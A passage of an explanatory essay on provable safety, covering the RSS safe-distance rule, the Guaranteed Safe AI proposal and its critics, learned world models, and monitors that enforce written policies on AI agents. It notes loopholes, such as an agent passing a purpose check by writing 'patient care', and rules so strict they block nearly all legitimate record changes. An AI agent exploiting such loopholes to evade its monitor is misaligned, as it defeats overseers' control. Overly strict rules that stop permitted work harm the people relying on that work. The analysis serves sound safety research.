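Some assumptions are hard to monitor because they concern rare events. A car's computer can measure its speed continuously, but it can't measure how hard the car would brake in an emergency without braking hard. By the time it detects that the brakes are too weak, the fallback may not have time to work.

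A monitor also depends on its sensors. One that used the same landing-gear signals as the braking logic at Warsaw would have registered the plane as still in the air. If a neural network interprets the sensor data, engineers also need to know how large its errors can be. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes "perception contracts", which set limits on those errors. Researchers prove that the vehicle is safe if the errors stay within the limits, then estimate statistically how reliably they do.

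### How much room to leave behind another car

The safe-distance rule for self-driving cars shows how much can depend on a few assumptions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents it as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye that formalises an interpretation of the legal duty of care. No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because others may drive into it, so RSS aims for the car never to cause one, provided other drivers behave within reasonable limits.

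One of the rules is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case, that car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for. The rear car goes on accelerating until it responds, and then brakes until it stops. The rear car must therefore keep at least this distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, the distance is zero. The symbols have these meanings:

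- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car can accelerate during that time.
- b is the least the rear car will brake afterwards.
- B is the most the front car will brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

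Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Before responding, the rear car travels 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

The proof that this prevents collisions is short. Before the cars can collide, the gap between them must shrink to the safe distance. The rule requires the rear car to begin its response at that moment, and the distance given by the formula is exactly enough for it to stop.

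If the rear car's tyres are worn and it can brake only at 3 m/s², its braking distance rises to 80.7 m and the gap it needs rises to 76.7 m. With the 56.5 m gap that the rule prescribes, it has 60.5 m in which to brake after responding. It starts braking at 22 m/s, and 22² − 2 × 3 × 60.5 = 121 = 11², so in the worst case it hits the stationary front car at 11 m/s, or about 40 km/h. The proof is still valid, because it applies only to cars that brake at 4 m/s² or more.

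Changes to other assumptions have similar effects:

| Conditions | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| As assumed | 56.5 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Wet road: rear car brakes at 3, front car at 6 | 68.3 m |
| Rear car brakes at 3 | 76.7 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 81.5 m |
| Rear car takes 2 seconds to respond | 91.0 m |

Strauss and Mitsch used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the distance given by the formula prevents collisions, and that any shorter distance leads to a crash in the worst case.

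The formula also depends on assumptions that none of its symbols represent, such as that both cars are moving forwards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe two cars climbing a hill slowly, where the front one slows down and rolls back into the one behind. They handle cars moving towards each other with a separate formula.

### Choosing the numbers

The rear car cannot determine how hard the car in front can brake, so someone has to choose a value for B. A higher value makes the assumption more likely to be true but requires larger gaps. In the extreme case, a car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set the values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

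Choosing B is therefore partly a decision about how much risk to accept to keep traffic moving. Measurements can show how often cars brake harder than a proposed limit, but they can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, a page in the documentation for its RSS software, presents its values as suggestions open for discussion.

The meaning of b also needs care. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, defines b as the hardest comfortable braking and B as the front car's hardest emergency braking. If comfortable braking falls short, a car with good brakes can brake harder, but on ice it may not be able to.

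*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) found that when the rule has to cover the full variation in vehicles, roads and weather, allowing for the worst case may leave a car much less freedom to move, and that in some situations nobody can guarantee safety. Under the rule's formula, if the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s², while the front car is on dry road and can brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance at 20 m/s is 238 m. Few drivers would leave such a gap, and on a busy road other cars would fill it.

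Strauss and Mitsch tested controllers in simulation. In one test, a faulty controller let the rear car accelerate for one time step too many. The ModelPlex monitor raised an alarm early enough for the correct response to have prevented the collision. In another, two cars drove towards each other and braked, and they stopped much closer together when the response time was set to 1 second than when it was set to 6. Such tests can expose faulty code and show engineers what a choice of parameters means in practice. They can't show that a real car brakes at 4 m/s², because the simulated car brakes at whatever rate the engineers enter.

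One of the main advantages of a formal model is that a track test can measure braking quickly. The alternative is to test the whole safety claim by driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving. They want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer, and calculate that showing this would take about 30 billion miles. Any change to the driving software would mean starting again. Even then, the evidence would be weak, because a car that causes an accident once in N hours on average has about a 37% chance of causing none in N hours of testing.

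The model replaces this nearly untestable claim with several that engineers can test separately, such as how quickly the car responds and how hard it brakes. The derivation connecting them also needs checking. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected a small error in the original derivation, which Thusitha Parakrama of Mobis Parts Europe had pointed out on LinkedIn.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

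Following another car is a narrow task, and the physics is familiar. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar approach for AI systems in general. It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

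The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier must approve its outputs before they take effect. The paper's examples include translating programs from C into Rust, screening orders for synthetic DNA, giving medical advice and designing ways to stabilise the climate. The world model for medical advice would have to describe the human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

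| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything that people might want in every context |
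| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated tests that adapt to the system's responses | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A learned simulator whose workings nobody can inspect is a level 1 world model. A level 4 world model has a proof connecting it to the laws of physics. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which must at least establish how much of the range of possible situations it has not yet covered.

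Improving the verifier doesn't improve the world model. A short formula in the paper shows how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a proof covers n steps, the guarantee holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

After 1,000 steps, this is about 90% if ε is 1 in 10,000, but only about 37% if ε is 1 in 1,000. ε has to come from comparing the model with the world, because the verifier can't supply it.

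A world model can include a range of possible human behaviour, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe whatever people do within that range. The paper doesn't propose to predict exactly what people will do. The safe-distance rule, for example, covers any braking by the driver in front up to 8 m/s², without predicting whether they will brake.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that look for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup that can take over. The backup is needed because a self-driving car, for example, can't switch off its controller while moving. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, has funded research on this approach through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

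### Can it work outside narrow domains?

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds think supporters of this approach promise far too much. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the popular software testing tool Hypothesis, made his case in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A co-author of the 2024 paper has published a reply to both critics.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time listing specific threats and checking whether each is real. The co-author replies that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can inspect them. Jackson's lift example supports this reply, since an expert can dispute the 8-inch figure only if someone has written it down. But writing assumptions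 down helps much less when nobody knows how to test them, as is the case with the critics' main examples.

Dickson compares the proposal with existing practice on NASA's Perseverance mission. Engineers verified that certain internal faults would not make the lander's software fail, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land safely. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed only about a fifth of the risk to software. Dickson also asks how the buyer of a machine with a safety proof could know that the proof describes that machine. Its circuits might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, so someone would have to inspect the hardware as well as the proof.

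#### Unknown biology

Both critics discuss an earlier proposal that machines for making DNA should have to prove that their products are safe. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson thinks predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Even with a better simulator, researchers would need detailed measurements of the body to start from.

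The co-author replies that safety doesn't require such precise predictions. To infect someone, a virus has to get into human cells. A checker could therefore compare each protein the DNA codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the DNA if any pair might let a virus in. It would need to model only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, but those mistakes would not endanger anyone.

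This is much easier than simulating a body, but the guarantee is narrower. The test assumes that harm comes from a virus entering cells by itself. Dickson points out that DNA can cause harm in other ways, for example if someone inserts it directly into a human cell, and the test wouldn't cover these. The 2024 paper also suggests a more modest goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That requires a list of sequences and no model of the human body, but it leaves out unlisted pathogens.

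#### Models that err on the safe side

The reply about DNA is an example of a more general defence, that a model can be useful without being exact if it includes everything that could really happen. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 20 or 40. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation. If a system is safe in every case the model allows, it is safe in the real case.

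Hatfield-Dodds doesn't believe that anyone can build such models for complex domains without making them vacuous. The safe-distance rule gives both sides some support. It covers every driver who brakes at up to 8 m/s², without a theory of how drivers think. But the range has to be wide enough to include how drivers actually brake and narrow enough to let the car move, and Koopman and colleagues found that these aims can conflict on real roads. Nobody has shown that a suitable range exists for a domain such as medicine.

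The critics' case is strongest for human psychology. Dickson asks how a model could determine whether a chatbot's answer will mislead someone, when the answer might end up in an email, a social media post or a political speech. Including a range of possible reactions in the model doesn't help, because if the model allows people to react in any way at all, any answer might do harm and the verifier must reject every answer. The co-author largely concedes this point. She doesn't think the approach is promising for making chatbots safe, or for problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their differences average out over a large population.

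#### Narrow uses and short guarantees

The co-author instead recommends the approach for fields with well-understood science, such as electrical grids, supply chains and software for critical infrastructure. Each application would be narrow, but the same tools could produce many of them. Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters cite closed domains to argue the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of much more general AI to argue it is necessary. He welcomes verified software, but thinks machine learning will do better at many tasks and that machine-learning systems will still need other safeguards.

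He also thinks that plans to monitor the world model are excellent but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", but a proof that depends on assumptions is different from an unconditional guarantee, and a monitor can warn people when the assumptions fail. *proveably safe self driving cars*, a discussion of RSS, suggests the term "provable safety modulo assumptions".

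Monitoring also makes shorter guarantees useful. In one design that the co-author describes, a simple, trusted controller is ready to take over from an advanced one. The verifier only has to show that the simple controller could still recover from any state the advanced one reaches in the next two steps or so, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. The world model then needs to be accurate only over a short period, although it must still be right about what the simple controller can do, including, for a car, how hard it can brake.

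The two sides also disagreed about how much AI would help. Dickson accepted that it would help with proofs but doubted that it would help enough with modelling and specification, where he saw most of the difficulty. AI has since become extremely good at proofs, as the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. It has improved at modelling software too, and the Specula agent got full marks on SysMoBench's tasks. But software is unusually easy to model, because engineers can read its code and record as many runs as they like. Neither is possible with a human body, so progress on software is only weak evidence that AI can model biology.

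### When an AI system learns the world model

Many developers now train world models on video, sensor recordings and records of robots' actions instead of writing them by hand. Training is quicker, and a learned model can cover environments that nobody could describe in equations. But nobody has written down the learned model's assumptions, so a reviewer has no figure like "8 inches" to question.

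Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) warn in a Stanford University policy brief, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, that an error in such a model passes to every system trained in it and every certificate or decision based on it. They are especially concerned about developers who use one model for both training and testing. Suppose a model understates how easily cars skid in the rain. A car trained in it may learn to drive too fast, and it will still do well in tests that use the same model.

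For example, suppose a learned model used with the safe-distance rule gives every car, front and rear, wet-weather braking of 4 m/s² when the true figure is 3 m/s². With the same speeds, response time and acceleration as before, a car may learn that a gap of 31.5 m is enough when it needs 35 m. It will never crash in the simulated worst case, but on a real road it could hit the car in front at about 16 km/h. If a hundred companies use the same model, all of their cars may make the same mistake in the same storm, and more simulated driving would not reveal it.

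Checking the simulator against the world once is not enough either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an argument that applies to any simulator, learned or not. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving program almost perfectly. The developers then change the program, and about once in a hundred million times the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old version never did this, so the earlier comparison gives no reason to think the simulator correctly predicts how people react to it. Each new driving program can take the simulator into situations where nobody has checked it.

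Realistic pictures can also make a model seem more reliable than it is. Zhang, Wald and colleagues note in a brief that a generated building may look solid even though the model has no stable structure for it. They reviewed the existing benchmarks for world models, some of which test basic physics, and concluded that none is an adequate basis for policymakers to approve a model for safety-critical use. This conclusion doesn't come from opponents of the technology, since Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs a company that builds world models.

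Better predictions may not solve the problem. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model can learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions without representing what would happen if visibility got worse during a particular journey. Engineers need to know what would happen to decide when a car should slow down or stop. Learned models also usually leave out a system's intended operating limits, so engineers have to record and monitor those separately.

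For now, the main remedy is evidence from outside the model. Zhang, Wald and colleagues recommend rigorous field tests until better measurements exist, and monitoring and incident reports after deployment. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* proposes that deployers should first have to show that the learned environment is valid for the intended use. A model good enough for planning a warehouse may be useless for testing brakes. Deployers should also know where the model stops being reliable and what the system will do there.

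Buyers may find it hard to get this evidence. A city that wants a self-driving shuttle needs to know how the shuttle handles rare and dangerous situations, and often only a simulator can test enough of them. The company selling the shuttle may have the most useful simulator, because its simulator includes private details of the vehicle's sensors and known faults. Zhang, Wald and colleagues want independent evaluators to choose the test conditions as well as run the tests, because otherwise the city may see only the conditions in which the shuttle does well.

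## What happens when a written policy becomes rules an AI agent must obey?

A company's policy is much simpler than traffic or the human body, and its authors are usually available to explain it. Turning it into enforceable rules should therefore be one of the easier cases. Three systems show what can still get lost between the text and its enforcement:

- Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. Businesses already use this service.
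- LeanGuard, the Lean monitor that Sankar and colleagues built, checks the tool calls of customer-service agents. They tested it on simulated customers.
- A pipeline by Mondl and colleagues turns a written policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar rules. They tested the rules on recordings of agents at work.

### Drafting the rules

A language model writes the first draft in all three systems. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, presented Amazon's method, and An, Bayless and colleagues published a later version under the same title in 2026. It works as follows:

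1. A program splits the policy document into passages.
2. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that it can formalise, and writes variables and rules for them.
3. If a rule is malformed, the model sees the error and tries again.
4. The program merges variables from different passages that seem to mean the same thing, then combines all the rules.

One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, far more than most reviewers would read closely. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a "fidelity report" that scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately. The report also links each rule and variable to the statements in the document it came from, so a reviewer can compare them.

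AWS then recommends two kinds of test. In a generated scenario, the service presents a situation that the rules allow, such as a newcomer who qualifies for parental leave. A reviewer marks it as possible or impossible and explains why, and the service proposes changes to the rules. These scenarios test only the rules, because they are already written as values for the variables. A question-and-answer test pairs a customer's question and a chatbot's answer with the verdict that the checker should reach, so it also tests the translation of ordinary language.

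Formalising a document one passage at a time can separate a rule from its exceptions. When An and colleagues applied the method to Ryanair's refund policy, an early passage denied refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. A later passage granted refunds in special circumstances, such as when the airline had refused to let the passenger board. The model wrote both as unconditional rules. These rules contradict each other for a passenger who was refused boarding, so the checker could not approve a correct answer about that passenger's refund.

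The document also left unanswered questions that a model could not settle. It offered a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but did not make clear whether passengers who flew anyway would qualify. Revising the rules took several person-hours.

Sankar and colleagues had a much smaller set of rules to check. A model drafted the Lean definitions, and people reviewed and corrected all 45 rules by hand. The rules cover 43 tools and take up 583 lines.

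Mondl and colleagues relied on automatic checks instead. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the Cedar rules and revised them using feedback from Cedar's analysis and from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which compared the rules with the source text. The paper reports no comparison of the finished rules with human judgements of what the policy means.

### The part that stays in prose

Some sentences in a policy never become rules. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, measured how many by sorting the requirements in three policies for AI agents. Two came from existing benchmarks, and the third was the 88-rule medical policy that Mondl and colleagues later used. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 of those rules from a description of the agent and its tools, and the other 38 came from an automated analysis of possible hazards. No medical expert took part, so the policy may differ from what a hospital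 would want.

Hong and colleagues first set aside sentences that only gave information, requirements that the agent's behaviour could not affect, and medical rules that made no sense for the available tools. They then asked whether program code could enforce each remaining rule.

| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by program code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline agent | 51 | 42 |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 |
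| Medical-records agent | 57 | 34 |

Most of the enforceable rules needed only simple checks, such as whether the customer cancelling a ticket is the one who owns it. The team wrote code for 23 of the 34 medical rules, and the benchmark already enforced another. The remaining ten could be expressed in code, but they required medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug, and the team had no expert available.

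Most of the requirements that code could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, forbade it from making things up, prescribed the order of a conversation, or depended on common sense. An example of the last kind is the airline's rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

An engineer can make the compensation rule enforceable by changing it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check this perfectly, but the rule would block a customer who writes "I want compensation for the delay". The new rule is stricter than the original policy, although a company might accept that in return for certainty.

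The Cedar rules also leave out large parts of the medical policy. Four of its eight sections have no Cedar rules, including those on how the agent presents itself and how it discusses clinical reasoning. In the privacy section, Cedar limits the size of record searches but doesn't enforce the requirement that the agent refuse to help identify anonymous patients. Cedar can block a tool call, but it can't control what the agent tells a user.

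Mondl and colleagues report that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 handwritten ones, but they do not say how many of the 88 requirements are covered. Their evidence is that the Cedar rules blocked more of the recorded runs, which is an uncertain measure of coverage because a rule that is too strict also blocks more runs.

### What VALID means

Once a company has approved its rules, Amazon's checker translates each chatbot answer into the variables those rules use. By default, three language models do this separately. Each translation consists of premises, such as the customer's age, and a claim, such as that the customer qualifies for a discount. The checker's confidence in a claim is the share of translations that logically support it, and by default all three must support it. A solver then compares the claim with the rules.

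An and colleagues describe a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 fee. Visitors may pay up to half of the admission with credits, which cost 60 cents for each dollar of admission, but using them limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no. Without credits, the price is $37.50 × 0.6 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, so the chatbot seems right. With credits, the price before tax is $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125. The senior can cover $15 of this with credits that cost $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash. The total is then $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, so the senior can get in.

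The checker returns SATISFIABLE, because the chatbot's claim is true in one case and false in the other. It also returns both cases, so the chatbot can revise its answer to mention the credits. Two Claude models from 2025 had judged the original answer correct.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the rules and the premises |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts them |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false |
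| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict the rules or each other, or the rules themselves conflict |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few of the translations agree |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The policy has no variables for what the text describes |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or its translation exceeds the checker's limits |

A VALID verdict applies only to what the models translated. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". Suppose the policy allows late homework with a doctor's note, and has a variable for whether the student has a note but none for whether the note is genuine. The translation then records only that the student has a note, so the rules allow the late homework and the verdict is VALID.

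A chatbot's claims can also go untranslated. If it tells an employee that she qualifies for leave and that her manager cannot refuse the dates, a check against a policy with no variable for dates can confirm only that she qualifies. AWS therefore returns any untranslated premises and claims with the verdict. The service doesn't block answers, so the company's developers must decide what to do with an answer that was only partly checked.

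### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), the announcement that made the service generally available, doesn't define the figure in its title. The closest match in the paper is a measure that An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

They tested the checker on questions about policy documents. They began with correct answers that people had written, and made wrong ones by removing conditions, reversing claims or combining contradictory conditions. Only a VALID verdict counted as approval. With three translations that all had to agree, the checker made these 1,689 decisions:

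| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

Soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%, but a checker that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. This checker approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was about 42%.

An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can raise its soundness score by refusing to approve answers. They chose the measure because companies with thousands of conversations a day wanted to know how often any given request would get a wrong approval. A customer who has just seen an approved answer needs to know how often approvals are wrong. Of the 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18.

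The agreement requirement accounts for much of this caution. With a single translation, the checker approved 317 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct approvals.

These results are for policies that nobody had reviewed, and review seems to help. In 62 tests on the Ryanair policy, human revision reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 and raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 of a possible 44. But the sample was small, and the team kept only about a third of the cases separate from the revision.

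A chatbot can also use the checker's findings to rewrite a rejected answer. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The same checker approved the new answers, so the increase doesn't show that 46% were correct. In a separate test, 14 questions had no answer in the source document. After up to ten rewrites, the checker approved an answer to one of them, while a panel of AI judges used in the same way approved answers to nine.

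### Eighty-eight flagged conversations

LeanGuard blocked every forbidden call, but an AI judge still flagged 5.6% of conversations for breaking the written policies, compared with 9.7% without the monitor. When the monitor also told the agent which rule it had broken and suggested what to do, the judge flagged 6.5%, a small rise that could be due to chance.

Sankar and colleagues examined the 88 conversations behind the 6.5%. The judge had objected to 97 calls in them:

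| Reason for the objection | Calls |
|---|---|
| The judge doubted a customer's consent that the monitor had on record | 38 |
| The judge lacked a fact that the monitor had | 22 |
| The agent handled the customer's requests in a particular order | 14 |
| The agent transferred the customer to a person | 11 |
| The agent lacked consent for an action that needs none under the Lean rules | 7 |
| The call only read data | 3 |
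| Other matters with no Lean rule | 2 |

Many of these objections were mistaken. For example, the judge objected when agents switched on roaming for customers whose phones were abroad, because it didn't have the record of where the phones were. It also objected to the order in which agents handled requests, which the written policies don't regulate.

Others exposed gaps in the rules. Agents sometimes transferred customers to a person too early, and no Lean rule covered this. The rules also set no limit on the total mobile data an agent could add, and did not require the agent to collect all the items for an exchange before making it.

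The 38 disputes about consent are harder to classify. The experiment had no real customers, so another language model read the conversation and filled in a simulated confirmation screen. That model sometimes made mistakes, such as recording an approval but omitting the customer's limit on what they would pay. The judge may therefore have been right in some of these cases, even though the monitor had a confirmation that looked valid.

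We therefore can't treat 6.5% as the rate at which guarded agents broke the written policy. The fall from 9.7% is more informative, because the judge probably made many of the same mistakes on the unguarded conversations.

### Who supplies the facts?

A monitor needs facts about each call, such as who owns an order and whether it has arrived. LeanGuard gets them from an adapter, a program that reads the company's database. The proof that the monitor obeys its rules assumes that the adapter reports the database correctly. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of adapter faults involving the precision of prices, not because they broke a rule.

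Cedar evaluates each request without using earlier ones. Mondl and colleagues therefore wrote a program that reads the conversation so far and gives Cedar a set of true-or-false values, such as whether the agent has switched to a different patient.

One of these facts doesn't seem to match the written policy. Before changing a record, the agent must restate the patient's name with a date of birth, a record number or both, and get the user's confirmation. The Cedar rule checks only whether a fact called pending_write_confirmed is true. According to a comment in the policy file, it becomes true when the agent has restated the record number and the date of birth, and the user has confirmed.

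If the program follows that comment, Cedar blocks an agent that gives the patient's name and date of birth, even though the agent has met the written requirement. Cedar's analysis can't detect the problem because it doesn't cover how the program decides that a fact is true. This rule fired 416 times in the recorded runs, as often as any other.

Another rule is meant to ensure that agents use patients' data only to care for those patients. When a tool call has a field for its purpose, the rule blocks the call unless the field contains "patient care". But the agent fills in that field, so an agent with some other purpose can satisfy the rule by writing those two words.

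### Policies whose terms need interpreting

Some rules depend on facts that are not in any database. Suppose an AI support agent must pass a conversation to a person once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times, even in different words. A program can count the complaints, but it needs a language model to recognise that two differently worded complaints are about the same problem.

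Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, turn such policies into programs that put narrow questions to a small language model and combine the answers with ordinary code. Their method builds the program as follows:

1. It starts with a program that asks the small model one question, whether the input complies with the whole policy.
2. It runs this program on examples that people have labelled.
3. A stronger model works out which question or line of code caused each mistake, and revises the program.
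4. Other agents write new examples on which the program and the policy might disagree.
5. A "teacher" model labels each new example without seeing its author's intended label. The method keeps the example only if the two labels match.
6. After at most eight rounds, it chooses the program that does best on the original human-labelled examples.

Mazza and Levi tested this on four tasks, including the one about repeated complaints. The programs averaged between 0.78 and 0.87 out of 1 with GPT-5.4 nano answering the questions. The same model scored between 0.38 and 0.60 when it simply received the policy and gave a verdict.

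The programs' results also varied less. On one task, two open models that ran the programs gave different answers across five attempts on 5% to 7% of examples, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 working from the full policy. Lower variation makes the system more predictable, but a badly worded question can produce the same wrong answer every time.

The agents that write new examples and the teacher that labels them all run on Claude Opus 4.8. If that model misreads a clause, the teacher's label can match that of the agent that wrote the example, and the misreading enters the training examples. The human-labelled examples can expose this only if they include a case to which the clause applies. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that a program's correctness depends on how the teacher interprets the policy.

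These scores are too low to support a guarantee. LeanGuard could use a model's answer to "did the customer ask for compensation?" as a fact in one of its rules, and the proof about the monitor would still hold. But whenever the model answered wrongly, the monitor would enforce the rule based on false information.

### Legitimate work that gets blocked

A rule that stops bad actions can also stop good ones, and this has been measured better for some of the three systems than for others. Amazon's checker withheld approval from 962 of 1,131 correct answers. An and colleagues expect companies to have the chatbot rewrite such answers or to pass them to staff, which takes extra time and work.

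LeanGuard's effect on completed tasks was smaller. Agents completed 72.7% of their tasks without the monitor, 68.9% when it only refused calls, and 70.9% when it also explained why. The drop to 70.9% could be due to chance. Nearly all of the loss was in the shop tasks, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with explanations.

The shop also had a rule that let agents modify an order only once, which was stricter than its written policy. This rule accounted for most of the 164 calls that LeanGuard stopped only because of its two stricter rules. Sankar and colleagues don't report how many tasks failed for this reason. Of the 1,613 calls that broke a Lean rule, 344 had no remedy because the action was already done or not allowed. The others needed a different tool, an earlier step, the customer's approval or a different value. In a later analysis of the 252 calls with a wrong value, such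 as the wrong payment method for a refund, Lean found a permitted version for about a third.

Blocking bad calls doesn't always reduce success. Hong and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed 67% of medical-records tasks with their 23 rules in force and 59% without them. In the in-car tests, success rose from 59% without rules to 72% with them. They think this happens because an agent without rules may finish with the wrong action, while a blocked agent learns what was wrong and can try again.

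The Cedar rules for the same medical agent may have been much more restrictive. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs and counted those in which Cedar would have blocked at least one call. The table covers the runs in which the agent tried to change a record:

| Tools in the recorded runs | Ordinary tasks blocked | Tasks designed to provoke violations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
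| A separate tool for each operation | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| The same tools with the 23 handwritten rules | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues treat a higher block rate as better, but a single rule that blocked all changes would score 100%. Their rules blocked almost every run with an attempted change, whether or not the task was designed to cause a violation. The block rates also depend on more than the translation of the policy. Of the 29 rules that fired, 14 came from the code that Hong and colleagues had written, because the policy text lacked the necessary details.

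Many of the blocks may have been correct, since an agent that never confirmed the patient's identity did break the policy. In live use, the agent could also have responded to the block by asking for confirmation, which a recording can't do. But the study didn't measure how many tasks an agent could complete under these rules, so nobody knows whether a hospital could use it. Mondl and colleagues warn that when rules are too narrow, developers turn the protection off.

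## What should be shown before deployment?

A hospital deciding whether to use the medical-records agent would need an argument that the agent, with its rules in force, does what the hospital wants. Knowing how many calls the rules block would not be enough. Engineers use an assurance case for this, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

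Evidence needs an argument that connects it to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety case for an AI system because it cites evidence that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack without explaining why the evidence supports that claim. A report that 300 tests all passed has the same weakness unless it explains where the tests came from.

### The case for a refund agent

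Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to handle its refund requests, about 2,000 a week. The agent may refund at most $500 per order, and a monitor checks each refund before it goes through. The shop has a proof that the monitor never passes a refund that the monitor's rules forbid, so verification is complete. The shop must still establish five other claims, and it should decide in advance what would make it reject each one.

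| Claim | Acceptable evidence | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The terms are grounded | A written definition of each term, and a comparison of recorded values with the facts for a random sample of orders | The database marks a refund as "paid" when the bank has rejected it |
| The rules accept what is wanted and reject what is not | Scenarios drawn at random from real use and judged by people who handle refunds; high mutation scores | Three $400 refunds on one order all pass |
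| The assumptions hold in the stated conditions of use | Measurements in those conditions, including the busiest days | During a sale, the database runs ten minutes late and the monitor misses recent refunds |
| Every requirement left out of the rules is on a list, and something else covers it | The written policy, with each sentence marked as enforced, covered in another way, or accepted as a risk by a named person | The list relies on staff to catch rude replies, but no staff read the conversations |
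| The shop will notice if the domain changes | Monitors on the assumptions, regular audits, and a rehearsal in which someone changes the policy | A month after the rehearsal, the rules still enforce the old policy |

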